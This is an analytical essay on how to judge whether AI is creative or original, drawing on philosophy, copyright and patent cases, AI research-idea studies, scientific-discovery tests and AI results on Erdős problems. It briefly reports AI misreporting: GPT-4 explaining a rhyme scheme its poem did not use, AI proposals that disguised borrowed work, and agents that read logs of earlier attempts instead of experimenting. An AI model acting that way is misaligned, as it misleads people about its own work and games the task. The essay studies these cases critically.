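Defenders of the intentional agency condition often appeal to how people ordinarily talk, so Pearson and colleagues looked for evidence in published writing. In the first version, they counted the phrases "AI creates", "scientist creates" and "painter creates" in Google's collection of books published from 1900 to 2022 and in a large database of online newspapers and magazines from 2010 to 2022. "AI creates" rose sharply in books from about 2017 and also became more common in the news.

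They acknowledge that some of these uses may be metaphorical, unreflective, critical or ironic, and that common usage may be wrong or not reflect anyone's considered view. They claim only that the trend undercuts the idea that speakers share a stable intuition about intention.

The counts don't support even that. "AI creates" also occurs in phrases unrelated to creativity, such as "AI creates jobs" and "AI creates new risks". The phrase would become more common simply because people wrote more about AI, and the news figures are absolute counts. The data also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss the period when most people first saw a program write a poem. The current version uses the phrase "creative AI", which is closer to the question, but its data also end in 2022.

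#### Bias, and where they would keep the condition

Their other evidence is that people give lower ratings to work labelled as made by AI. They call any departure from blind ratings a distortion, but when people are rating creativity itself, this assumes from the start that the maker doesn't matter. Runco's reasoning about authenticity makes the opposite assumption, that the maker does matter, also without arguing for it.

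Pearson and colleagues would keep the intentional agency condition where it is useful. A love letter by ChatGPT fails because a love letter's value depends on somebody having meant it. Psychologists who study human creativity also need to know that chatbots did not fill in their questionnaires. Few patients would care, however, whether a language model that found a cure for cancer had meant to find it.

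### Whether a machine could meet a process criterion

Pearson and colleagues assume that AI has no intentional agency, which they think requires consciousness. Other philosophers have questioned whether human creators always meet the condition of intentional agency. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter written in late 2023, Peter Langland-Hassan quotes the songwriter Paul Simon, who told an interviewer that he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. Neil Young told the same interviewer that he stops as soon as he notices himself thinking.

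Langland-Hassan argues that such songs are neither intentional nor accidental. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the strings harmonise, and this is not accidental even if the player did not intend it. He thinks experience tunes a songwriter in a similar way, and training tunes a neural network.

The songwriter examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Young did not plan the line that came to him, but he sat down to write a song, stopped when it wasn't working and started again when it was. That seems to be enough purpose and evaluation for Gaut, who also thinks a creative act must be partly unplanned. The guitar example is stronger because it shows that a criterion can exclude accidents without requiring intention. But a criterion that excluded only accidents would also count Gaut's tree as creative, since its canopy is no accident either.

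Langland-Hassan also considers the philosopher Amy Kind's suggestion that one might withhold judgement until machines can explain how they arrived at their work. When he asked GPT-4 for a poem and then for its reasons, it readily generated an explanation for choosing an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB. He points out that many artists can't explain where their best ideas come from either. If anything is missing, he thinks it may be an individual perspective, because general models, trained on nearly everything, have no distinctive voice.

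Another approach is to keep the condition and argue that machines meet it. In *Can AI create with flair*, Helliwell examines Gaut's account and asks whether flair is possible without agency. In a summary of the paper, Helliwell concludes that AI can create with flair.

In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (June 2026), Yong Zeng agrees with Runco that novel output is not enough. But Zeng avoids claims about consciousness or inner purpose and bases ten requirements on what a system does. The system must represent its surroundings, identify what is wrong or missing there, intervene, observe the consequences, update its knowledge and reconsider which part of the situation to attend to. The goal may come from outside, so a system that responds to a prompt can still qualify. A program that produces one picture from one request would meet few of these requirements,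 while an automated laboratory that ran experiments and revised its plans might meet several.

Zeng published this list when AI agents were already taking on such work, and a developer could set out to meet most of it. The last requirement, "human-AI co-living", is different because it makes respect for human agency and flourishing part of being creative. But people can be creative while doing harm, as the philosophers' example of torture devices was meant to show, and nobody could have met this requirement before AI existed.

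### Human authors in copyright law

In law, who owns a work depends on who made it. US copyright law requires very little creativity, but it does require a human author. In 1991 the Supreme Court required only that an author create a work independently and with a "modicum of creativity".

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this rule in 2018 by applying to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. An appeals court agreed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

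The appeals judges considered what the Copyright Act implies about authors, not whether the picture was creative. An author owns the copyright from the start, it usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, and the Act provides for the author's surviving spouse and children. A machine can't own property and has no family or lifespan in this sense. A Copyright Office manual from 1973 already required a work to owe its origin to a human agent, so nobody had to revise the rule to exclude the Creativity Machine.

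Copyright law does not require intention in the way Gaut does. In a 1951 case about copies of old paintings, a federal appeals court said that a copyist's bad eyesight, or "a shock caused by a clap of thunder", might produce a new variation, which the copyist could adopt and copyright. On that reasoning, the visitor who knocked over the paint might own the copyright in the result.

If a person can adopt an accident, it is not obvious why they can't adopt a picture they picked from hundreds that a program made. In the copyrightability part of its report on AI, published in January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control to make them authors. It compared choosing among a program's outputs to tending a "living garden". Pollock did not control exactly where each drop landed, but he chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to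 apply them. Pearson and colleagues make a similar point about Napoleon, who asked the painter Jacques-Louis David to show him calm on a fiery horse but is not credited with the painting's creativity.

People can still copyright what they add themselves, such as a drawing of their own that remains visible in the output or a creative arrangement of generated pictures. In practice, it is hard to separate a person's contribution from the system's. Jason Allen, who won the Colorado prize with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, said he had entered at least 624 prompts. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture in 2023 because he would not exclude the parts Midjourney generated.

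### Inventors and the flash of genius

Patent law used to have something like a process criterion for human inventors. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a patent on a cordless cigar lighter for cars, saying that a new device must reveal "the flash of creative genius, not merely the skill of the calling". Read literally, this favoured sudden inspiration over the patient trial and error of industrial laboratories.

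Congress removed the "flash of genius" test in the Patent Act of 1952, under which nobody can lose a patent because of "the manner in which the invention was made". An invention must instead be non-obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. This is a product criterion, so a drug that chemists found by screening thousands of compounds can meet it as well as one that came from a sudden insight. In 1966 the Supreme Court accepted that Congress had meant to abolish the test, but said that it had used the phrase only as a rhetorical embellishment.

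The change helped human inventors, but a patent application must still name an inventor, and Thaler lost here as well. He had applied for patents on a food container and an emergency beacon, naming another of his programs, DABUS, as the inventor. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the Patent Act's word "individual" means a human being. An inventor is the person who conceives the invention, which courts define as forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing in the mind. How an invention came about therefore still matters in deciding who invented it, even though Congress had stopped considering it in deciding whether the invention deserves a patent.

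The US Patent and Trademark Office has changed how it decides whether people who use AI qualify as inventors. Under its February 2024 guidance, it considered whether each person had contributed significantly, using the test that courts apply to joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025, and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception to the person using it. Neither version allows a machine to be an inventor.

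This is a problem when a model proposes a complete molecule and a chemist only recognises that it is good. Courts have let people patent accidental discoveries once they understood what they had found, but it is much less clear that understanding a program's proposal amounts to conceiving it. If it doesn't, a new, useful and non-obvious molecule may have no inventor. Applicants then have a reason to understate the program's role, and the Patent Office normally presumes that the people they name are the inventors.

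### Credit for the maker and the quality of the work

Questions about praise, responsibility and ownership can't be answered from the work alone. The teacher in Runco's example has to know who wrote the assignment, a court needs a person to hold responsible for an ingenious fraud, and someone has to be able to license a picture or sue over it. A criterion about the maker is appropriate for these purposes, and should not be abandoned just because machines improve.

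A criterion about the maker is a poor measure of what machines can do, because a machine fails it whatever it produces. Runco's revised definition requires more than originality and effectiveness, so he can accept that AI's products have both. The dispute then moves from evidence about the products, which can accumulate, to claims about a machine's inner life, which are much harder to check.

In patent law, an examiner can conclude that an invention is new and non-obvious and still reject the application because no human conceived it. Someone who wants to reserve the word "creative" for people could likewise record separately how original and effective a machine's work is.

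## Originality in scientific research

Many journals and conferences hide authors' names from the reviewers who judge whether a manuscript adds anything new. Anyone who doubts the reviewers can search the literature for an earlier version. Later influence is a slower check, and it can overturn the first impression. When Max Planck proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy only in fixed amounts, even he treated the idea as a formal device for getting the right formula. Physicists came to see it as a principle of nature through Einstein's work in 1905 and the quantum theory that followed, as Balani and Panda (2026) recount in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*.

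Language models make the quicker checks less reliable. A model is trained on far more text than any reviewer has read, and it can reword an old method so thoroughly that a search misses the source.

### How new an idea looks and how new it is

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared project proposals by an AI system with proposals by 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each researcher had ten days to write one proposal and received $300, with the chance of a bonus. The AI system used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it retrieved published papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, discarded the roughly 95 percent that were near-duplicates, expanded the rest and ranked them in a tournament. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that experts could no longer tell which ones people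 had written.

Seventy-nine reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The human proposals averaged slightly higher for feasibility, 6.61 against 6.34, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers did not submit their best ideas. Most thought of their idea on the spot, spent about five and a half hours on it and ranked it around the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to predict which ideas the other half would rank high or low, the predictions were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 72 percent for submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading AI conference. This disagreement makes the scores noisy, but it doesn't explain why the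 AI's ideas would score higher.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 specialists to assume that a document was copied and to look for the source. All 50 documents were AI-generated. Gupta and Pruthi had produced 36 with Si and colleagues' code, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. When a specialist reported heavy borrowing, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score in light of their replies. They confirmed heavy borrowing in 12 documents, or 24 percent. Including the claims they could not check, because the authors didn't answer, raises the figure to 36 percent.

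One of the confirmed cases was among Si and colleagues' examples. It proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was the same as a 2023 paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how similar the model's answers are to one another. The rest of the method matched the earlier paper step by step, as that paper's authors agreed. The reviewers in the 2024 study had missed the overlap.

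The two results are compatible because the experts answered different questions. Si and colleagues' reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal and mostly judged how new it seemed to them as experts in the field. Some did search the literature, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to dispute a proposal's novelty. But an idea can be new to an expert without being historically creative in Boden's sense, and testing that requires someone who sets out to find the idea in earlier work.

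Copying could still have decided the 2024 comparison. If the reviewers had caught about 17 percent of the AI proposals as copies and given them the lowest score, 1, while the rest kept their average of 5.64, the AI's lead would have disappeared. But this calculation leaves the human scores unchanged, and Gupta and Pruthi did not check any human proposals for copying in the same way. Their specialists had also been primed to find copying, and in four cases the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the specialists' copying score by at least two points out of five. So AI proposals often looked newer than they were, but these studies don't show whether the model borrowed more than researchers do.

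Software did not help much in detecting unoriginal work. Si and colleagues' system compared each proposal with the ten closest papers in an academic database, but this filter removed only about 1 percent of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested such filters on 480 papers that they had told GPT-4o to paraphrase. When a model was given both the paraphrase and its source, it recognised the copying 89 percent of the time. When it had to find the source itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51 percent of the time and GPT-4o 69 percent. Turnitin, a commercial service, caught none of the 36 paraphrases it received. Newer models may search better, but they will probably still have trouble finding a paper that describes the same thing in other words.

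A proposal also has to work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up to the 2024 study, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned proposals, and reviewers scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the score changes. After execution, novelty scores fell by 1.05 points for AI ideas and 0.01 for human ideas. AI ideas scored higher than human ideas for effectiveness before execution, 6.00 to 4.83, and lower afterward, 4.13 to 4.78, although the final difference was not significant. The researchers had changed only details of the experiments, so they probably didn't spoil good ideas. More likely, the first reviewers had been guessing what would work.

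### An AI paper in peer review

Passing peer review seems a firmer criterion, since reviewers see results and the system's developers don't set the standard. Sakana's AI Scientist generates an idea for a machine learning project, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results as a paper. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. They gave one of Sakana's papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and rejected the other two. Sakana then withdrew the accepted paper, as arranged in advance.

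This was a real but modest pass, since workshops accept most of what they receive and Sakana's own reviewers thought that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Sakana's staff had also picked which of the system's papers to submit, which matters because a system whose papers each have a one in ten chance of acceptance will get at least one of ten accepted about 65 percent of the time. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) criticizes research on AI reasoning in general for unreported failures and missing records of human involvement, which can make models look more capable than they are.

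Peer review is also a weak test of originality. Gupta and Pruthi examined ten papers written by an earlier version of the AI Scientist, and the researchers whose work it had drawn on confirmed heavy borrowing in three.

In 2026 *Nature* published a human-written paper about the system. Its publication shows that reviewers thought the system was worth reporting, but not that the system's own papers meet *Nature*'s standard.

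Conferences responded mainly with rules about responsibility. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for everything in the paper. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, instead asked for papers with an AI system as first author. Both rules are maker criteria, used to decide whom to blame or credit, and neither changed how new an idea had to be.

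### A discovery confirmed in the laboratory

Another criterion is that a machine should discover something that experiments confirm. By one account, a robot scientist called Adam did so long before language models. Adam studied the functions of yeast genes. It stated competing hypotheses in logic, chose tests that would tell them apart, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. King led the project, but the standard is demanding because Adam handled the whole research cycle, even though its field was narrow.

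Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses, covers a much wider field and less of the cycle. Its best-known result, from 2025, concerns a puzzle in microbiology. Some pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles turn up in many different species, although the viruses that help them spread usually infect only a few. The work divided like this:

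1. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had chosen the problem and spent years on it. They had found that the DNA makes its own shell and takes tails from various viruses. The tail determines which species the particle can enter. Their experiments supported this, but they had not yet published it.
2. They gave Co-Scientist a short background text and the question.
3. Co-Scientist searched the literature and, within about two days, ranked the same explanation first among several.
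4. The researchers recognised it as right, because they had already done the experiments.

Co-Scientist therefore contributed a hypothesis, while people supplied the question, the evidence and the judgement that the answer was correct. The full answer had not been published, but much of it had. In 2023 Penadés's group had reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and Penadés later said that all the parts had been published separately and the system had put them together.

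In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity and another linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while no paper linked the oil to the disorder directly. King treats Swanson's hypothesis of such a link as a founding case of discovery from existing literature. If Swanson's combination was an original discovery, so was Co-Scientist's. But Swanson had to notice that the two sets of papers belonged together, whereas Penadés had told Co-Scientist where to look. King still considers people better than AI at telling important questions from merely manageable ones.

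### The jump to general relativity

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a criterion for AI: a model taught only what people knew by 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Combining known results would not obviously be enough to meet it. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if this is possible, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He had earlier asked a similar question about games, whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented Go.

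A few weeks before the summit, his colleague Tom Zahavy (2026) had argued in *LLMs can't jump* that language models could not do it. Zahavy starts from a diagram Einstein drew for a friend, with sense experience at the bottom and axioms at the top. Logic leads from the axioms down to statements that people can check, but only an intuitive jump leads from experience up to the axioms.

Zahavy describes the jump using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Using Newton's law to work out where Mars will be next week is deduction, and extracting a law from years of recorded positions is induction. Abduction is proposing a cause or rule that would explain a surprising result, with no guarantee of being right. Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but he argues that neither kind of reasoning could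 have produced general relativity.

Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and there was hardly any before general relativity. The one known anomaly in Newton's theory was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Training changes a model to reduce its errors, so a model with almost no error would have had no push towards a new theory. Zahavy suspects that a system rewarded for compact descriptions would have kept Vulcan rather than adopt curved geometry, which makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. Deduction couldn't have supplied the new axioms either, because it starts from axioms.

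Einstein imagined what a falling person would feel. He also pictured a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects dropped in the box would all reach the floor together, whatever they were made of, just as they do on Earth. He concluded that the two situations are physically equivalent, an idea now called the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks this reasoning relied on remembered physical sensation, and that AI will need simulated worlds in which it can act.

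He concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. He also concedes that it might even have avoided the mistake of 1913, when Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity.

Balani and Panda reply that the jump doesn't require a body. They argue that Planck introduced his fixed amounts of energy because classical physics predicted that a warm object should radiate infinite energy, not because of any physical sensation. They are right about sensation, but they oversimplify the history. In 1900 Planck already had a formula that fitted new measurements and was looking for a theory to justify it, so he relied partly on induction. Balani and Panda also report Zheng-Xin's reply that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's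 equations largely by deduction. But Feynman began with quantum field theory, which nobody had in 1911, and he already knew the equations he was trying to reach.

Their own explanation is that being wrong has no consequences for a model with fixed weights (the numbers set during training), so nothing forces it to give up a rule. That may be true of a model between updates, but training changes the weights in response to errors.

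*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of the claim experimentally. It breaks the jump into four steps and covers the first two: whether a model can abandon its usual answer when stated constraints rule it out, and whether it then finds the right one. Several models could do both. The experiment did not test whether models can work out for themselves which constraints matter, as Einstein had to.

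Balani and Panda describe an argument by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues that language models have only an "abductive appearance", because they learned from texts that already contain finished explanations. This criterion concerns how a model produces a hypothesis, so even a good hypothesis can't satisfy it. Hassabis's proposal at least offers a way to test whether a model is repeating an explanation, since it can't repeat one it has never seen.

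### Whether anyone could run the test

Einstein had the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907 and included it in a review of relativity he was writing at the time. A library that stops in 1911 therefore already contains the jump, and what remains is mostly the part that Zahavy thinks models could do. A test of his claim would need a library that stops before 1907.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article by Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes two experiments with models trained on old text. In one, Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed and imitated the style of old physics, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's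 idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment with the accelerating box, which supplies the idea that Zahavy says a model can't have.

Hla's result is weak evidence about what a larger model could do, because far less text survives from before 1900 than companies now use for training. A larger archive also brings more contamination from later text. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because archives contain wrong dates and scanning errors. A few stray pages hardly matter for general knowledge, but one misdated textbook with Einstein's equations in it could be enough to invalidate this test.

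Even with a clean archive, the model could still get help from later knowledge. Developers train models to follow instructions and reason, usually with examples from the present. Few physicists in 1911 thought that gravity needed a new theory, so asking the model for one would already give it a substantial hint, as Penadés's question did. This help would make the test easier to pass, so a pass would be hard to trust and a failure would be more informative.

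Researchers have tried to keep AI systems from drawing on published work at all. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, put AI agents into simulated worlds with invented laws that no book describes. But when the agents could see logs of earlier attempts, they sometimes read those instead of experimenting. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns known discoveries into puzzles without the technical vocabulary of their field, though a model that can rewrite a weighted adjacency matrix as a resonance graph may also be able to recognize a discovery rewritten this way.

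Very few human scientists would pass this test either. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that the physicists Albert Michelson and Hendrik Lorentz kept believing in the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel, even though they knew experiments had failed to detect it. Einstein abandoned it in 1905. Even fewer scientists came close to general relativity. David Hilbert nearly reached the final equations in November 1915, but only after Einstein had explained the problem to him. Einstein himself needed eight years and Grossmann's help, and he would have failed if the test had ended in 1913.

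Lorentz, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1902, would therefore have failed too. A model's failure would be weak evidence about whether it could do the kind of original work that most scientists do.

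## Famous open problems and proofs in mathematics

A list of unsolved mathematical problems makes a good criterion because the problems are public before a machine tries them and other people can check the answers. AI systems have worked most on the problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for many of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. It lists about 1,200, and a little over half are open.

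"Open" here means that Bloom knows of no solution, so an open problem may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price fed batches of the problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning 2025 Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier one.

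Later that month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 open problems it had given to the company's Gemini model. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature. In May a second DeepMind team solved 9 out of 353, at a few hundred dollars each. That is under 3 percent, but some people had already concluded from the early solutions that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and were still open only because nobody had tried them.

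Bloom thought this was plainly wrong. On 16 April he published "Top 10 Erdős Problems", a half-joking list of problems that mathematicians had studied hard for decades. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had settled the unit distance problem, which was on the list.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n-1$ such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

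Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until some longer distance became the unit. A grid point has only 4 others at distance 1, but it has 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$, since $65 = 1^2+8^2 = 4^2+7^2$ and one can swap the two numbers or change their signs. If the grid shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$, there are about $8n$ unit distances. The trick works because 65 is 5 times 13, and both of these primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Another prime of this kind doubles the count again, so $\sqrt{1105}$, where $1105 = 5 \times 13 \times 17$, gives 32 partners. But the distance has to fit inside the grid, and a grid of $n$ points has room for only so many primes. Writing $u(n)$ for the largest possible number of pairs, this construction gives

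$$u(n) \ge n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$. As $n$ grows, the fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$, which left a lot of room for him to be wrong.

He was wrong. OpenAI (2026) announced that for infinitely many $n$ there are arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for a fixed $\delta$ above zero. The model's proof did not give a value for $\delta$, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that 0.014 is possible. The gain is tiny in practice, since $n^{0.014}$ only reaches 2 at about $3 \times 10^{21}$ points, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed increase in the exponent.

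Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof, together with reflections by nine mathematicians who studied it. The idea is roughly this:

1. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Number theorists know many larger number systems with similar arithmetic, and each has a degree $f$ that measures its size.
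2. Erdős kept one number system and used more primes as the grid grew. The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and lets the degree grow. In a suitable system, one ordinary prime such as 101 breaks into more and more factors as $f$ increases, so it can do the work of many primes.
3. The numbers in such a system form a regular pattern in a space with $f$ coordinates, each of which is itself a plane. The construction takes a bounded piece of this pattern and keeps one coordinate, which gives a set of points in an ordinary plane.
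4. The set has at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ unit distances, where $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $f$ and $B$ is larger. The exponent is therefore at least $\log B/\log A$, however many points there are. With invented values of $A=100$ and $B=107$ it would be about 1.015.

The construction needs infinitely many number systems of growing degree that stay manageable and in which the chosen prime splits completely. Number theorists already knew how to build these, but few of them worked on the unit distance problem.

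Several of the nine explain why people had missed the counterexample. Bloom says a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed, think other number systems might help, and know the relevant theory. Sawin points out that anyone who replaced Erdős's number system with another fixed system would have got exactly the same bound, and so would have had no reason to think the choice of system mattered. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited degree. He had considered letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

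They differ over how much credit the model deserves. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if experts like the nine had spent the same amount of time looking for a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one. She may well be right, but the instruction to look for a counterexample was already a large part of the solution. She also notes that the announcement leaves out the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work.

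### Gowers's relief and his measure of difficulty

W. T. Gowers, one of the nine and a Fields medalist, at first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, which was a "big relief".

Gowers's reason was that he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying a lot of things until it got lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had solved a closely related Erdős problem by bringing unexpected tools into the subject, and those tools had not been enough for this one. Gowers made clear that he was describing what he could imagine without having seen the solution, not claiming that the model had been lucky.

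He then asked whether anyone can still identify a mathematical ability that people have and AI lacks, and how one would demonstrate it. He expected any difference to be one of efficiency. To make that measurable, he suggested scoring a proof by how much help an expert would need to find it. Suppose the shortest sufficient hint is $k$ bits long, meaning a string of $k$ zeros and ones that an agreed book translates into advice, and that with this hint the expert needs time $t$. The difficulty is then something like

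$$2^k + t$$

The first term is there because an expert with no hint could try all $2^k$ possible strings. Here is an invented example, counting one hour for each string tried:

| Length of hint, $k$ | Strings to try, $2^k$ | Expert's hours with the hint, $t$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,500 | 1,532 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 200 | 1,224 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 20 | 32,788 |

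The difficulty of this proof is 1,224, because a ten-bit hint gives the lowest total. A longer hint saves the expert time but is too hard to guess. The formula allows only an hour for each guess, but following up a bad hint usually takes much longer. If each of the 1,024 hints took 200 hours, the expert would do better to work unaided for 5,000 hours. Gowers acknowledges that the measure needs adjusting for this.

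A count of the hints an expert would need, measured in bits, also has to allow for how surprising each hint is. "Look for a counterexample" is worth one bit to an expert who thinks the conjecture is as likely to be true as false, but four bits to one who gives it a one in sixteen chance of being false. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. He thought an expert could get most of the way with this hint, a generic one about generalising Erdős's grid, and one from Sawin about letting the degree grow. The hints were therefore fairly short in total, and he guessed that Guth and Katz's proof would have needed quite a bit more.

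A system that can test a million hints a day would get through every 20-bit hint in about a day, but the 40-bit hints would take it 3,000 years. Trying every hint can therefore find proofs with short hints, but a system that finds a proof with a long hint must be good at choosing what to try.

Gowers's first reason for relief held for six months. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about infinitely many numbers that no lucky example could have established. Four days later, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps stays within a reasonable bound that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Someone could find an algorithm by luck, but the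 proof has to cover every possible input. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems of her field. The other, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, was disproved the same day by a counterexample of the kind Gowers had found easier to imagine.

His second reason, that AI finds only proofs with short hints, is harder to check. The Riemann proof is enormous, but a long proof can follow from a short hint. Claude also had human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge's suggestions to Claude were hints in Gowers's sense. Someone with the transcripts could estimate how many bits they contained and whether Claude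 would have found the proof without them.

Gowers said in May that he didn't expect his relief to last, so it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the criterion. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

Other predictions did worse. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis. In March Tao had said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Five weeks after the podcast, Alpöge announced the proof. Zador, who is not a mathematician, likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search. People had thought the problem required deep insight, but once a machine solved it, the method was compared to mere search, as had happened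 with chess. The comparison may be premature, since hardly anyone yet understands the ideas in the proof.

### Tao's five goals

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture in July, Tao (2026) sets aside the question of what AI can do. He assumes that it will soon handle a reasonable share of research-level problems and asks what mathematicians want from solving problems in the first place. He states the goal five times, and each time a failure forces him to add something:

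1. Solve as many unsolved problems as possible. People who pursue only this produce a lot of wrong solutions. Any mathematician with a public email address gets a steady supply of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and did so long before language models.
2. Solve them and verify the solutions. Now the danger is a correct proof that nobody understands, including whoever prompted the AI for it. Bloom's website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs that no expert has vouched for.
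3. Also communicate the solutions clearly. Tao thinks a text can be too polished for this. Human authors leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which tell the reader where to slow down. A smooth proof can be easy to read and hard to learn from, and other mathematicians may never use it.
4. Also have other mathematicians digest and accept the solutions. Even then, published results can pile up faster than anyone can work them into a coherent theory.
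5. Also incorporate them into the definitive theory of the field, where each result has its best proof rather than its first one. Tao considers this the slowest stage and the most valuable.

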